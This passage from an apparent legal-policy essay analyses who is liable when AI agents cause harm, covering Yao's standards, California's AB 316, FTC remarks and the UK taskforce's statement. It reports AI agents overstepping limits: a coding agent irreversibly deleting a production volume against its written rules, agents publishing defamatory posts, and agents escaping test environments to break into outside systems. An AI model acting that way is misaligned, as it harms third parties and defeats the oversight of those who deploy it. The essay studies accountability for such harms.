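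Several companies often fit this description. In the PocketOS case, someone had given the agent a routine job, and it deleted the volume to clear a problem that came up during it. The token permitted the command, but the written rules forbade it, and the agent took an irreversible step without confirmation. Under Yao's questions, the deletion therefore looks like an unauthorised means, which would free PocketOS from liability as the user. But PocketOS, like Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, had helped make the deletion possible, so it could still be liable as a deployer. The same could apply to the person who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh, since that person apparently configured the agent as well as using it.

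*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests extending respondeat superior to agents that act for "designers or users", which leaves a similar choice open. The British law on self-driving vehicles that Interface takes as its model is clearer because it specifies who is responsible in place of the person in charge.

The contractor comparison can also reward users for giving vague instructions. Suppose two people ask agents to sell their used cars. One writes only "get the best price", while the other lists the faults to disclose and forbids any false statement. Both agents lie about the mileage. The second user was more careful, but looks more like an employer because they gave more directions about how to do the work. Yao would raise a user's share of the fault for knowingly switching an agent to an autonomous mode, but this does not address users who say too little.

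### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, which would require four features:

- **Confirmation:** Before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it will do and waits for approval.
- **Clear uncertainty:** When someone may rely on a recommendation, the product shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Checks during the work:** The agent periodically compares what it is doing with the user's goal, especially on long or sensitive tasks.
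- **Reliable logs:** Whichever company controls the recording keeps prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao points out that coding agents already ask for approval before some technically risky commands. The standard would extend this practice to actions with legal consequences, such as signing a contract or publishing a factual claim about someone. A user could waive some confirmations, but permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let an agent invent defamatory claims.

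One advantage of Yao's standard is that a court could check whether a product had these features without judging the quality of the model's output. But a feature can exist and do little, like the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. So a court would also have to decide whether a confirmation step worked, which would require some of the technical evidence Yao hoped to avoid. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmations and that researchers need to test the standard.

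The logging rule is better designed because it assigns logging to the company that controls the recording and lets a court draw conclusions against that company if the log is missing or incomplete. Courts could divide the other features the same way. A missing confirmation step would count against the company that built the agent, an unnecessary credential would count against the deployer, and a model's tendency to guess would count against the model's developer. This would do much to settle whether the developer or the deployer is responsible, though it would make the contractor comparison largely unnecessary.

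### Autonomy as a defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars any company or person who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to developers, deployers and users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it.

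TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill more broadly. Defendants might then be unable to present evidence about the AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text expressly allows defendants to present such evidence.

The amendment was fair, but it leaves room for an argument close to the banned one. A developer may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the action or that the deployer gave the agent too much access. The law still allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", a phrase that presumably excludes software, but it has no rule for dividing fault among people and companies. Jurors who would have blamed the agent could still shift that blame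 to the victim, as some did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, took a simpler position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he refused to treat agents as having "wills and desires of their own". He said audit trails showed that people had told the agent to do what it did in many incidents where companies had described it as breaking loose. He compared agents to tools and said "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences.

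Ferguson is right that a company should not be able to pass off its own instruction as a machine's decision. But his hammer comparison fits the harder cases badly, because a hammer doesn't choose what to hit. Nobody at PocketOS told the agent to delete the database, and Heyneman did not ask for a sponsorship. The comparison also favours toolmakers. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool people could use to create fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose product, and the FTC later withdrew the order.

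Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, notes that Reuters took the Austin remarks as aimed at developers, but that the person giving the instruction often works for the deployer. Hennis adds that the remarks were made at a conference and are not a rule. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they create a de facto federal standard for detailed logs. That probably goes too far, though a company under investigation would certainly be better off with such logs.

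### What someone should have foreseen

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement is more specific about who would pay. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers a "developer and/or deployer" highly likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. The statement is not binding and covers only unintended harm.

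The taskforce treats human misuse differently from an agent's autonomous acts. A knife maker is not usually liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's own decision breaks the link between the maker and the injury. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that if an agent's decision also broke the link, there might be nobody left for the law to hold responsible, which is a policy reason to treat the two differently.

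Foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Herbosch's argument implies that it is much easier to predict that a coding agent with broad access might destroy data than to predict the particular deletion at PocketOS. Yao accepts that a broad description, which Lior favours, can establish that a company had a duty to take care. It is less useful for deciding how to divide the loss, because the developer, the deployer and perhaps the user could all have foreseen the same general danger.

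The taskforce's guidance is that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to its expert group. In the PocketOS case, that would make Cursor more likely to be liable than Anthropic. But the taskforce expects contracts to divide most losses within the supply chain. In September 2026 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that the freedom to divide losses by contract lets powerful developers pass liability too easily to deployers that are less able to prevent harm.

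Whittaker reports that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system under English law, so English law would also reject Yao's use of frolic and detour. A court would instead look for a careless human or company, or for a duty that someone could not delegate. Mishcon de Reya notes that if several companies' carelessness contributed to the damage and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, a court might not require proof that avoiding one particular mistake would have prevented the harm. This makes it easier to hold several companies liable, but it does not set each company's share of the liability.

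Under the taskforce's treatment of defamation, as Mishcon de Reya reports it, a person counts as a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if they reviewed the AI's output beforehand, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements in the course of business. An operator who ran the agent as a hobby and never read its posts might therefore have a better defence than one who tried to check them. That would be an odd result for someone in Shambaugh's position, and a court could correct it by treating the decision to let an agent blog unsupervised as authorisation.

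### Whose intention it was

Laws against fraud and hacking often require intent, which is hard to find when an agent chose the method. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, warns that an agent could commit an act that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm of Georgetown University gave similar testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The main American hacking law covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and Ohm does not think it extends easily to agents.

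A white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, offers a way around this problem. They call an AI agent a "phantom agent" because it acts in the world but has no standing in law. As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the white paper argues that courts already assign intentions without examining minds, for example when they attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. A court could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to a person or company, without making the agent a legal person.

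Gervais and Nay would have the court consider five factors:

- how far the agent went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether the setting was risky or the people affected were vulnerable.

This would help the victim of an agent's fraud, because the case would not fail for lack of a human fraudster. But most of the factors describe the agent, so they are better evidence that there was an intention than of whose it was. Gervais and Nay say the intention may belong to a developer, deployer, integrator or user, and they do not prescribe how to divide responsibility among them. A user who asked for a place in a fitness class could object strongly to being treated as an intentional hacker. Ordinary negligence would be a fairer basis for that user's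 liability, even if the developer's conduct justified something more serious.

The table applies the four positions to the PocketOS deletion.

| Position | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | No defendant could avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own | How to divide fault among Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS and Railway |
| Ferguson's remarks | The FTC would look for the people behind the agent and examine the logs | Who answers for a deletion that nobody ordered |
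| UK taskforce's statement | The developer, the deployer or both would probably be liable for a foreseeable kind of deletion, subject to the ordinary limits on claims | Which of them, and in what shares |
| Gervais and Nay | A court could treat the agent's conduct as intentional if a legal rule required it | Whose intention it was |

### When one company had every role

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Other companies later reported similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had acted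 recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

Accounts of these incidents differ on how much people had asked the agents to do. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* says the OpenAI agent acted "without direct human instruction", whereas Ferguson says that logs often contain an instruction. Both can be partly right, since a model may have been told to attack a simulated target without being told to attack a real company. In Yao's terms, the testers set the goal but did not authorise the means.

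That distinction matters little when a company tests its own model. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, so excusing the user would not have excused OpenAI. It could change the model, limit its access, watch the test and stop it. No contract had given a customer a task it lacked the means to perform, and no other company had these controls, so a bad division of duties cannot explain the failure. Townhall reports that later accounts of the incident blamed the people responsible for monitoring and stopping the agent.

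A company that holds the whole duty may still perform it badly, but it is easier to hold to account, since Hugging Face does not have to work out which of several suppliers was at fault. The incidents also make it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen such an intrusion. If an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, however, the roles are separate again.

American authorities have mainly used existing powers to respond. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and agents that operated outside their test environments. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending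 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation can establish what each company did, but the FTC has not published a rule for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

Leading developers also made safety commitments at the White House in late September, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC could act against a company that broke them. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that the instruction followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The group warned that it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility", but Congress has not yet settled who would be liable.

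In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cited agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee's November report identifies gaps in the rules on containing models during training and internal use, reporting incidents, stopping dangerous systems and compensating victims. The containment gap matters most for a company's own tests, because no customer is there to notice a failure and the first outsider to learn of it may be the victim.
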